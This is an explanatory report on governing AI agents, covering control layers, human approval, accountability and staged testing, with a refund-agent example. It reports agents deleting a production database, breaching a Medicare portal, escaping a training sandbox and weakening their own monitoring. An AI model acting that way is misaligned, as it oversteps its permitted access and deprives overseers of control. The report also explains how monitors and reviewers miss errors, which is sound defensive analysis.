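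A list of permitted websites might not have prevented the breach. An agent asked to research medical spending in Australia has a good reason to visit the Medicare statistics portal, so the site could easily have been on the list. The company would have needed a narrower limit that let the agent request the published figures but send the server nothing else. The portal also had a flaw that a human attacker could have used, and Services Australia could have prevented this breach by fixing that flaw first.

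The people who write a control layer's rules cannot foresee every situation either, but some limits work without anyone predicting what the agent will do. If an agent's access token does not permit deletion, the agent cannot use it to delete data, whether it is confused, under attack or trying to be helpful. This is the strongest reason to add enforced limits after an agent has passed its tests. It applies much less to rules that depend on recognising bad behaviour, because those rules have the same kind of gaps as the tests.

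### Are controls harder to add later?

This is the least certain of the six premises, and Railway's experience provides evidence both for and against it. For years, its system had immediately carried out any request with a valid token, and customers wrote automated scripts that relied on this. Yet Railway added the 48-hour delay within days of the PocketOS deletion. When Abdelwahab wrote about the incident, the company had not yet decided how to improve the way customers choose tokens.

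Adding a delay is probably easy because most customers never notice it, but taking away access that people and programs already use is harder. In the six agencies' hypothetical procurement case, other agents come to depend on an agent with broad permissions, so narrowing those permissions could break several workflows at once. A company that starts with narrow permissions and widens them later avoids this problem, but the case includes no estimate of the extra cost.

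Parwani argues that a company with a control layer can change its policies without changing its agents. If so, the company can finish its rules after launch. Before launch, it mainly needs to route every action through a point where it can apply rules later, and to give no agent credentials that bypass that point. Tallam advises companies that already run agents to begin with a check just before each action, which suggests that they can add even this control point after launch. Adding it becomes more work as agents and tools multiply, but neither Parwani nor Tallam has measured how much more.

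### Who answers for an agent's actions?

An agent cannot pay compensation, lose its job or usefully explain itself to a court, so responsibility has to fall on people. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, says only humans can be accountable for what an AI system produces. Her colleague James Cook points out that it may be unclear which people are accountable, and he wants companies to settle this. Aquino gives the example of an employee who asks an agent about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, works out what the employee is entitled to, suggests dates and submits the request. If it gets the policy wrong, the responsibility could lie with human resources, the IT department, the compliance team or whoever owns the leave process.

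Naming an owner is easy and does not require a control layer, but an owner who cannot see or stop what the agent does is responsible in name only. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a nonprofit's comment on the Commission advisers' statement, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who checks a ranked list of applicants each morning. She may move any name, and her employer calls this the safeguard. She has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and cannot see what the ranking left out. If the list were unfair, her employer could blame her, though she could hardly have prevented it.

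A control layer lets the owner stop an action and records who delegated it. The record alone would be enough to assign blame, but preventing harm also requires the ability to stop the action.

Australia may turn this premise into law. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government announced a dedicated AI regulator with the power to impose significant penalties after the breach. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and its developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

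Such an offence would give AI developers a strong reason to keep evidence of their controls. It might not apply to a company that only uses an agent, like the online shop, and it does not specify which steps are reasonable. A court might accept well-chosen limits in individual tools as readily as a control layer.

### From "some control" to "this control layer"

A rule that took effect only at full-scale deployment would not have applied to any of the three incidents. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, the gym-goer was using a personal assistant, and OpenAI was training and evaluating a model, but each agent could reach somebody's live system. The incidents therefore support a requirement that begins when an agent gets that kind of access, which may be long before full-scale deployment. They also support restricting Parwani's concession about pilots to those with limited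 access, where conversational safeguards may be enough. PocketOS's staging environment did not limit access, because the agent could reach a token for the live system.

Volume is a separate reason for control. As the shop grows, the refund sum justifies a stronger automatic stop, even if the agent's permissions stay the same. A sensible requirement might set separate thresholds for access and volume.

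The incidents also do not show that the necessary control must be a separate layer. A narrower token, an authorisation check and a delay on deletions would each have prevented or reversed one of them. But the user could not have made some of these changes. Crane could have kept the token off his computer, but only Railway could add the delay, and only the gym or its software supplier could repair the booking system. A company that deploys agents will use many outside services and cannot inspect them all. Its own control layer is one of the few places where it can set limits without waiting for a supplier.

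A control layer can also keep a running total across tools, so it is better than separate limits at handling actions that are harmless individually but harmful together, such as a payment split between a refund and store credit. This argument becomes stronger as a company adds more agents and tools. The three incidents barely test it, because a limit on a single action could have prevented most of the harm in each.

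The case is weakest for agents that can do very little. Suppose the shop has another agent that only looks up delivery dates. It must not be able to read other customers' orders, but the order system can enforce that limit without an approval process, a running total or a human reviewer. Proponents of requiring the full control layer here too would have to show that it prevents enough additional harm to justify its cost. The Commission advisers avoid this problem by asking for stronger safeguards only where the risk, the autonomy or the difficulty of reversing an action warrants them.

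## What is the case against that requirement?

Some critics of the requirement expect it to slow companies down for little gain. Others worry that it would instead give companies an excuse to deploy systems they shouldn't. Few critics want agents to run without limits.

### The approval factory

Gartner analyst Tori Paulman warns companies against creating a "human approval factory", where people review, escalate and correct agents' work instead of doing something more valuable. In TechTarget's *Controlling AI models is harder than building them*, Paulman calls this an expensive bottleneck.

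Security specialists also object that human review can't keep up with AI agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. At a security conference covered in Witts's *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (2026), Vodafone's security chief, Emma Smith, said that having people review everything is "just not going to scale". Francis deSousa of Google Cloud said that attackers who break into a network now start spreading through it in under 30 seconds, down from more than ten minutes. An approver who needs four minutes would act only after the attack had begun to spread.

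DeSousa's point is about defence, where any delay helps the intruder, but a refund can usually wait. Speed is therefore a good reason to let an agent block an attack by itself, but a weaker reason to let it make payments, or send or delete things. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, said his company takes people out of the loop in some cases where it is certain that a threat is real.

The best reply is to require enforced limits on every agent and human approval for only a few actions. Smith's own argument supports this, because she said companies rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour and most on automated ones. Security leaders quoted in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) want task-specific permissions, monitoring and audit trails for agents, with human oversight for high-risk actions. The online shop's $200 limit reduces the number of reviewers it needs from 112 to seven.

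This works only if "high-risk" is a narrow category. In *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, Sarginson (2026) calls for human authorisation that a company can verify. ISACA's *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* describes one such emerging model, in which an agent must get a person's cryptographic sign-off for any high-risk operation, including financial transfers. If the shop applied that literally, it would still have an approval factory, because every $20 refund would need a signature.

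Selective approval also has drawbacks. Paulman advises companies to break workflows into parts, settle who may make which decisions, define supervisors' roles and make agents visible in the company's main records. Companies have to do this work before the agents save any time. Strict limits can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate tasks, as CaMeL's test results showed.

Some delay may be worthwhile. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) cites the argument that apparent inefficiencies in court procedure may give judges the pauses they need to exercise discretion. A pause before an AI agent deletes a database could be useful for the same reason.

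### An empty shell

Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, warns that human oversight of automated decisions in courts and public agencies could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Lawmakers like human oversight because it fits existing procedures and is easy to check. But even when the system's records prove that a person clicked the button, they can't prove that the person thought about the decision.

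A control layer's records have the same weakness. The sealed record of the $340 chair refund would look much the same whether the manager studied the photograph or approved the payment without opening it.

An overseer can also lack the power to change anything. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

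Better design can fix some of this. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can be a "veneer" over an automated process, but they think the arrangement can work if its designers build it deliberately and can give a substantive argument that it provides control. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, wants institutions that allow for the possibility that overseers are incompetent or have harmful incentives. By contrast, Verfassungsblog (2025) criticises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act for requiring "almost superhuman capacities" of overseers.

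The EDPS recommends that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone. The shop would therefore ask how much the refund agent could cost it if the manager approved everything. Her limit is $1,000 per refund, so the answer would depend on how many large refunds the agent could propose in a day. If the shop could not afford the total, it would need a daily limit in the software, which works even when she is not paying attention.

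### Who takes the blame?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people in automated systems can serve a function similar to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and operators relied on a misleading reading. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, but Elish gives more weight to the design of the control room and to managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

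A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to identify her correctly. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking and was relying on a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber.

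The case only partly fits Elish's idea. The authorities said Vasquez was streaming a television show, although her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program. Federal investigators called her failure to watch the road the main cause, but they also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers, and found that disabling the automatic braking had increased the risk. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Uber had replaced an automatic control with a person's attention, a mistake that a requirement for enforced limits could prevent.

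A control layer could still create a moral crumple zone. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A vendor could defend a control layer the same way, by pointing out that it sent the refund to the manager, who approved it.

But the operator is not always blamed. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer error. Elish notes that investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. The technicians also could not see that the machine had malfunctioned.

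Rules can also assign responsibility in advance. The US Market Access Rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls, and the SEC penalised Knight Capital rather than its technician. A requirement for AI agents could name a responsible executive. It could also make companies record what each reviewer saw and how much time they had, so that an investigator could tell whether the reviewer was careless or had been given an impossible job.

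### When better design is not enough

Ben Green surveyed oversight policies and found little evidence that people can do what the policies require. He argues that such policies also do harm by making officials feel safe about adopting flawed algorithms. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then point to staff review when somebody complains about errors.

Green finds this contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges use COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green objects that the tool is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

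Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks no form of human oversight could make police use of facial recognition appropriate, and favours banning it.

The argument applies even if reviewers do their job well. If they caught every false match, the police could still use the system for surveillance that Green considers unjust, and opponents would find it harder to object. Better design can therefore address complaints about a system's mistakes, but not the objection that nobody should use it for that purpose.

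Under Green's alternative, an agency must first justify the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public or a democratically accountable body must then approve the proposal before the agency can use the algorithm. Some uses would be off limits.

These examples show officials using oversight to defend their algorithms, but not how many agencies would have given up the algorithms without it. Green also writes about governments, whose decisions people often cannot avoid. A shop will not hold a public hearing on its refund agent, and the agent's main risks are errors and fraud, which better controls can reduce. But an agent that rejected job applicants because of their facial expressions could stay within every permission and still be indefensible. It would pass a requirement that only the controls be ready, so a company needs to decide first whether the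 agent should do the job at all.

### One gate for every agent

If every agent had to pass the same test, small firms would pay the most per agent. Suppose a control layer costs $100,000 to set up, however many agents it covers. A bank with 1,000 agents would pay $100 per agent, while a firm with four would pay $25,000. The small firm might give up on an agent that only looks up delivery dates, even though that agent could do little harm.

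People who would benefit from agents would also have to wait longer for them. Even *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists possible benefits, such as helping a blind person navigate a busy staircase.

EU legislators accepted a version of this objection when they limited the AI Act's oversight duties to high-risk systems. Green offers another way to vary the rules, based on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for the stakes.

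| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse when a trustworthy algorithm makes a decision that needs little discretion. Checking a refund against the price the customer paid probably needs little discretion, unlike deciding whether to make an exception for a customer who missed the deadline because of a bereavement.

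Grading the rules creates a new problem, because a company can save money by putting an agent in too low a category. Companies are also likely to make honest mistakes, as the gym-booking case showed. Categories based on what an agent can access and whether anyone can reverse its actions would catch more of these cases than categories based on the task's name.

The rule could also specify a result and leave the method open. If it barred agents from paying out more than a set amount without approval, a small shop could comply with a spending limit in its existing payment software instead of buying a control plane.

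### Failures that appear only in use

Some failures are almost impossible to find before deployment. Elish draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts are closely connected. Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system, yet several safeguards failed together. EDPS gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The system's training data had included too few such scenes.

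Rare faults are also easy to miss in a small trial. If a fault affects one refund in 10,000, a pilot that handles 100 refunds a day for 30 days has about a 26% chance of encountering it. At 10,000 refunds a day, the chance is 63% on the first day.

People's behaviour can change after launch too. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms shifted over time, so a test of reviewers before deployment can go out of date. Companies required to give complete proof in advance would therefore need evidence that only deployment can provide. They might respond with paperwork that looks like proof, which is the outcome Koulu fears.

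A staged rollout answers much of this objection, because each stage can provide evidence about whether to move to the next. Judah Phillips, an executive at Squark AI, told TechTarget that companies should start with assistance, then move to recommendations, approved actions and finally limited autonomy. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks similarly advises starting agents in "suggestion mode".

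Observing an agent that only makes suggestions reveals little about what it would do if a tool failed halfway through a payment, just as Knight Capital's staged installation did not reveal the error that ruined the firm.

Learning by use can also put outsiders at risk. Uber was testing its car on a public road, and Herzberg had not agreed to take part. A company therefore needs to limit the damage that the first live stage can do. It is reasonable to require these limits in advance, because an engineer can check before launch that an agent's token cannot delete data. But the company has to run the system to learn how often reviewers will catch bad refunds in their sixth month.

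### Does a control layer ask too little?

Mitchell and colleagues raise an earlier objection, to building fully autonomous agents at all. Their 2025 paper sorts systems into five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it selects tools and their inputs; at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

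Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can retain some control at the first four levels because developers decide what code the agent can use, so they could, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code might create a route that nobody thought to block. The researchers consider 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify the risk. They prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

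The paper's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument for human checks on catastrophic decisions, but it gives little reason to require them for refunds. The paper bases its general claim that risk rises with autonomy on an analysis of product claims, surveys and news reports, not on a count of how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

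The paper's definition of "fully autonomous" matters even more. Its table of levels includes any agent that creates and runs new code, which would cover Claude Code and Tencent's CodeBuddy. The text narrows this to systems that can do so "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a working control layer stops a coding agent from being fully autonomous. The paper also recommends reliable override systems, clear boundaries and ways to verify that agents stay within them.

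The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the constraints will hold. They probably will for a refund agent that has one tool and cannot run code. That is much less certain for an agent with internet access and broad credentials, especially since OpenAI's agents have escaped a test environment and weakened their own monitoring. Manheim and Homewood cite researchers who think it may be impossible to control the most advanced AI reliably. To account for that possibility, the requirement must allow for the conclusion that no available control is good enough.

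Many companies may not yet have the human control that Mitchell and colleagues want. In a poll by ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security professionals, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, though PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

### Who profits from the requirement?

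Much of the pressure to require control layers comes from companies that sell them. ISG's *Black Hat USA Governing Security at Machine Speed* observes that suppliers of identity, monitoring, security data and automation products are all trying to become the control plane for autonomous security. Each has a reason to define that control plane as something close to what it already sells.

Marketing can also draw attention away from simpler problems. Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* says that AI and newly funded marketing budgets crowded out familiar risks at the conference, such as weak browser and mobile security. It points out that agents act through existing systems, so an agent can easily do damage if those systems are insecure. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal fits this argument well.

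The press coverage also has commercial ties. SiliconANGLE published an interview in which the analyst Jon Oltsik said companies must know what agents they have before any control layer can work. The site disclosed that its video service was a paid media partner of the conference. Oltsik's advice is still sensible, and a company can follow it by making a simple list of its agents.

Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest on the other side of the argument, because the agents they sell are more attractive to customers if they need fewer approvals. At the conference Witts covered, OpenAI's Dave Aitel predicted that within a year people would no longer review individual code changes. He compared this to using a calculator without checking its internal operations. But unlike a calculator, an agent can respond differently to the same input and can be persuaded to do something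 destructive, such as deleting a database.

A commercial interest is a good reason to doubt claims that only the seller can check, such as how many attacks a product stops or how fast its market will grow. It is also a reason to question the inference from "agents need limits" to "companies need a separate control layer". But it does not cast doubt on the PocketOS deletion or on test results that independent researchers have reproduced. Evidence that hurts the seller, such as the miss rates Anthropic published for its own classifier, deserves extra weight.

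Public bodies with nothing to sell provide a partial check. The six cybersecurity agencies support strict limits and human control points, though they may lean towards caution because people blame them for breaches and rarely credit them for useful agents. The EDPS, also a public body, warns that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes.

A buyer can test a vendor's case by asking which past incidents its product would have stopped, and whether a cheaper change would have stopped them too. In the PocketOS incident, a token with narrower permissions would have been enough.

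## How can an organisation test whether its controls are ready for full scale?

Once a company has chosen its limits, it can start testing them by rewriting each requirement so that a system could fail it. "People oversee large refunds" is too vague, because almost any shop with a manager would meet it. "No refund above $200 leaves the account until a named person has approved it" is better, because a single unapproved refund would violate it and an auditor could check it against the bank statement.

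### Written, working and proven

*The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* (Loring and Baptista, 2026) separates three things that companies call a control. The stated control is the sentence in the policy. The operating control is the mechanism that carries it out, such as a refund tool that blocks unapproved payments over $200. The evidence of operation is the record of what the mechanism did. Auditors have long made similar distinctions.

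The two lawyers trace each control through eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. In the online shop, a refund above $200 is the trigger and the manager is the actor. She needs information such as the photograph of the damage, practical authority to refuse, and a request that arrives before the payment. The system must keep evidence of what she saw. Somebody must respond if the control fails, and the failure should lead to a change in the rule. A gap in one element can make the others ineffective. For example, if the trigger covers only single payments, two refunds of $170 never reach her.

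One properly approved refund proves only that the mechanism worked once. The shop would need to check a whole period, including the weekend when the manager was away.

Complete records can also document a control that failed. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send it before approval. If the log shows that approval came an hour after the payment, the company has good evidence of what happened, but the control did not stop the payment. The paper proposes replaying the same action under changed conditions, for example after withdrawing the approver's authority, to see whether the system still allows it.

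### The maturity model

Each control may work while the company has overlooked a whole class of risk. Manheim and Homewood adapted part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model into a five-level scale for "supervision", their collective term for control and oversight:

1. The team has not defined its risks, or uses controls without measuring them or knowing how they address the risks. It publishes nothing about them. Manheim and Homewood regard any controls at this level as "safety-washing".
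2. The team publicises its measures but chose them from a patchy view of the risks, so they miss important ones. It often claims wrongly that oversight has dealt with a risk.
3. The team correctly maps risks to supervision methods in public, but has no full process for monitoring all the important risks.
4. The team analyses trade-offs and documents suitable measures publicly, but only for some phases of development, or without continuous monitoring and reviews planned in advance.
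5. The team covers all appropriate risks that it has found itself or that others have disclosed in similar systems. It publishes its measures before even internal use, watches for new uses and risks, and prepares for the risks that remain.

The scale is better for finding gaps than for setting a pass mark, because it does not specify which level is enough for which agent. A team could also document its risks thoroughly while its reviewers missed most bad refunds. The emphasis on publication suits AI developers more than shops, since publishing a shop's fraud rules would help dishonest customers. Manheim and Homewood accept external review in place of public documentation when a company claims to be supervising a risk.

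They want a company to record seven things about each method: what it is, its timing and type, which risks it addresses, what people do, what conditions it needs, how it can fail, and how and when it will be reviewed. For the $200 approval rule, the conditions would include enough staff for 600 reviews a day, and the possible failures would include split refunds and a manager who approves by reflex. The company must then argue that its methods are sufficient for the risk, and it may find that they are not.

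### From isolation to full volume

Official guidance recommends deploying in stages but gives no thresholds for moving between them. Researchers broadly agree on the order. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) starts with replays of known failures, followed by simulations and attacks in a sandbox (an isolated environment). Next comes shadow mode, in which the agent works on live cases but its actions have no effect. A canary release then sends the agent a small share of live traffic, with a fast way to roll back.

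The table applies this order to the shop. The thresholds are invented, and the shop would first have to define a "harmful" refund, for example as one sent to the wrong person or issued for an order that never existed.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What lets it advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Pay invented customers in a copy of the refund system | The layer blocks every planted violation, and all payments stop when testers disconnect it | Any forbidden payment goes through |
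| Proposals only | Propose refunds for live requests, which staff decide and pay | 3,000 proposals without a harmful one; reviewers catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors | A harmful proposal or a missed target |
| Low limits | Pay up to 100 refunds a day, each within $200 and $5,000 in total | 3,000 payments without a harmful one; staff stop the agent within five minutes in a surprise drill | A harmful payment, a payment missing from the layer's records, or a failed drill |
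| Wider use | Pay 1,000 refunds a day, then 10,000 | 30,000 payments without a harmful one before the second increase | Any of the above, or a change of model, tools or permissions |

For the first stage, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends running complete workflows in a copy that closely mirrors the live system. The copy must hold no live credentials, or an agent tested there could repeat the PocketOS deletion.

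Shadow mode can expose problems in the existing process as well as in the agent. According to *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), it reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems and corrections that employees have been making unnoticed. If the shop's clerks have always fixed wrong order numbers by hand, the agent will have no instructions to do the same. The paper also lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid altogether, so a cautious shop might stop at shadow mode and keep a person responsible for every refund.

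Accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to move on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the shop's volume, the first system would need 960 more reviews a day than the second.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, bases promotion on how a system has used its existing authority rather than on its model's capability. If the system takes more unsupported actions or the coverage of its monitoring data changes, it returns to shadow mode until new tests justify another promotion. Good average performance should not excuse a broken rule either. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*,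 Lonkar (2026) proposes a scheme for agents that modify themselves in which no task score can compensate for failing a mandatory check.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) rolled out coding agents in stages, and IMDA includes the rollout as a case study. After testing for manipulation, hallucination and compromised tools, GovTech introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on lower-risk systems. The agents also had no connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link agents to outside tools.

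During that phase GovTech built central logging and tried a system that let agents reach approved MCP servers from a sandbox. Testers attacked these guardrails to check that they worked. The second phase, which was beginning in May 2026, makes the agents available to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. GovTech's own developers get the tool connections first, starting with the design program Figma.

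The first phase also led GovTech to change the controls. It fixed network problems, and it let users choose sandboxes in which an agent could run some commands without asking, because constant approval requests were tiring the approvers. The case is a good model for adding users, tools and systems separately, but it is less helpful for setting thresholds, because IMDA does not report what results allowed the second phase to begin or what would have stopped it.

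### Six measures and how they can mislead

IMDA suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they override the agent, though the override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate. A very short response time may indicate fatigue, while a long one may only mean that the reviewer stepped away with the request open. If managers set targets for either number, reviewers can meet them by rejecting a few harmless refunds or waiting before they click. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. If all reviewers see similar cases, such differences are harder to explain by the quality of the agent.

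An organisation can directly measure how well its controls detect errors by planting some. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes planting flaws throughout an agent's work and counting those that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know. Such tests probably overstate real detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Small tests are also imprecise. If a team catches 16 of 20 planted errors, its measured rate is 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

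Reviewers' confidence is no substitute for testing, as Yan's experiment also suggested. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

The time to stop an agent includes the time to detect a problem, begin a review and end the run. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run. Pistillo and colleagues would add up all three delays.

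A drill can make this total look too good if staff expect it or if it involves only one alarm. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a company able to review 50 flagged runs a week would need years to clear 5,000, although they accept that people might work faster in an emergency. The shop should also check whether payments already in the queue still go out after somebody presses stop.

To measure the share of actions that pass through the control layer, the shop needs a record other than the layer's own log. That log contains only the actions the layer handled, so it will always show 100%. Comparing it with the bank's list of refunds would reveal any refunds that bypassed the layer. Even if 99% of actions pass through the layer, the other 1% could include every large payment.

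Rollback is the easiest measure to overstate, since a shop can fully restore its database without getting its money back from the customer. *SecondChance* (2026) applies a stricter test by asking human annotators whether the wrong values are correct again, whether the agent told the user about the error before fixing it, whether the user agreed to the fix, and whether the agent made any other change without consent.

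Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple combined measure for companies that have nothing better:

Coverage × Detection × Remediation

If the layer sees 95% of harmful refunds and detects 80% of those, and the shop repairs 90% of what the layer detects, then 68% are repaired overall and almost a third are not, even though each individual rate is fairly high.

### How many clean refunds are enough?

Suppose the agent makes n refunds and none is harmful. If each has the same independent chance p of being harmful, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

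(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. After 3,000 clean refunds, the shop can be 95% confident that the harmful rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. At 10,000 refunds a day, that still allows up to 10 harmful refunds a day on average. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, or one a day, the shop would need about 30,000 clean refunds.

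| Clean refunds | Upper bound on the harmful rate | Harmful refunds a day that the bound allows at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, and it needs to be if the agent is to have a good chance of passing. An agent that harmed exactly 1 customer in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 refunds without harming anyone. To pass about three times in four, its rate of harm would have to be a tenth of the bound. The shop should also decide in advance what to do if a refund causes harm. If it allows one harmful refund, it needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support the same bound.

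A staged rollout makes these numbers manageable. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses aircraft as an example. A new type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, too few to prove that it will fly safely tens of millions of times. The tests only need to support the first six months of a small fleet, whose record then supports a larger one. In the shop's plan, 3,000 clean payments at 100 a day take a month and justify moving to 1,000 a day. Another month at that volume supplies the 30,000 needed for 10,000 a day. At each new volume, the shop can expect at most about one harmful refund a day. Going straight from 100 a day to 10,000 after the first month would have risked about ten a day.

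Refunds count as "clean" only if someone has checked them properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thorough the search for harm was. If checkers notice a share d of harmful refunds, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so it doubles if they catch only half. Checking also takes time. At four minutes each, 30,000 refunds take 2,000 hours.

Testing is impractical for ruling out very rare disasters. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would require three million trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that when the true rate is too low for any practical test to detect, organisations must rely on other kinds of evidence. The shop cannot show by testing that the agent will never empty the account, but it can cap total daily payments in software and test the cap.

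### When clean trials prove less

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but an agent's often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 refunds came from 100 faulty products, and the agent treated all claims about the same product alike. The shop would have closer to 100 trials, and the bound would rise to 3%, or 300 harmful refunds a day. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar objection to AI developers' safety results, because some of these results count repeated attempts at one task. It adds that a reported rate of "0%" means little without the number of trials.

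Errors that the agent and its monitor share also violate the assumption of independence, because a phrase that causes both to fail once may do so in every email that contains it.

Attackers break the assumption on purpose, because they can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where testers start an agent at each step ten times and it always fails. It then calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. A fraudster who has stolen a customer's login and can try a new story every day is closer to the second case. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the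 test cannot check.

Trial results are weaker evidence in new situations, even when nobody is attacking. The shop's March trial, for example, would not include Christmas returns. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in the car's safety only from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further old evidence adds little. The shop should therefore keep its March results but also collect new ones in December.

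### Changes that reopen the test

If a company puts a new model behind the same refund tool, it has a new agent for statistical purposes, because the old agent processed the 30,000 clean refunds. Lonkar would treat every modified version as a new candidate and freeze it before testing it on fresh cases. A company that fixes an agent after a failed test and then reruns the same cases learns mainly that it has fixed those cases.

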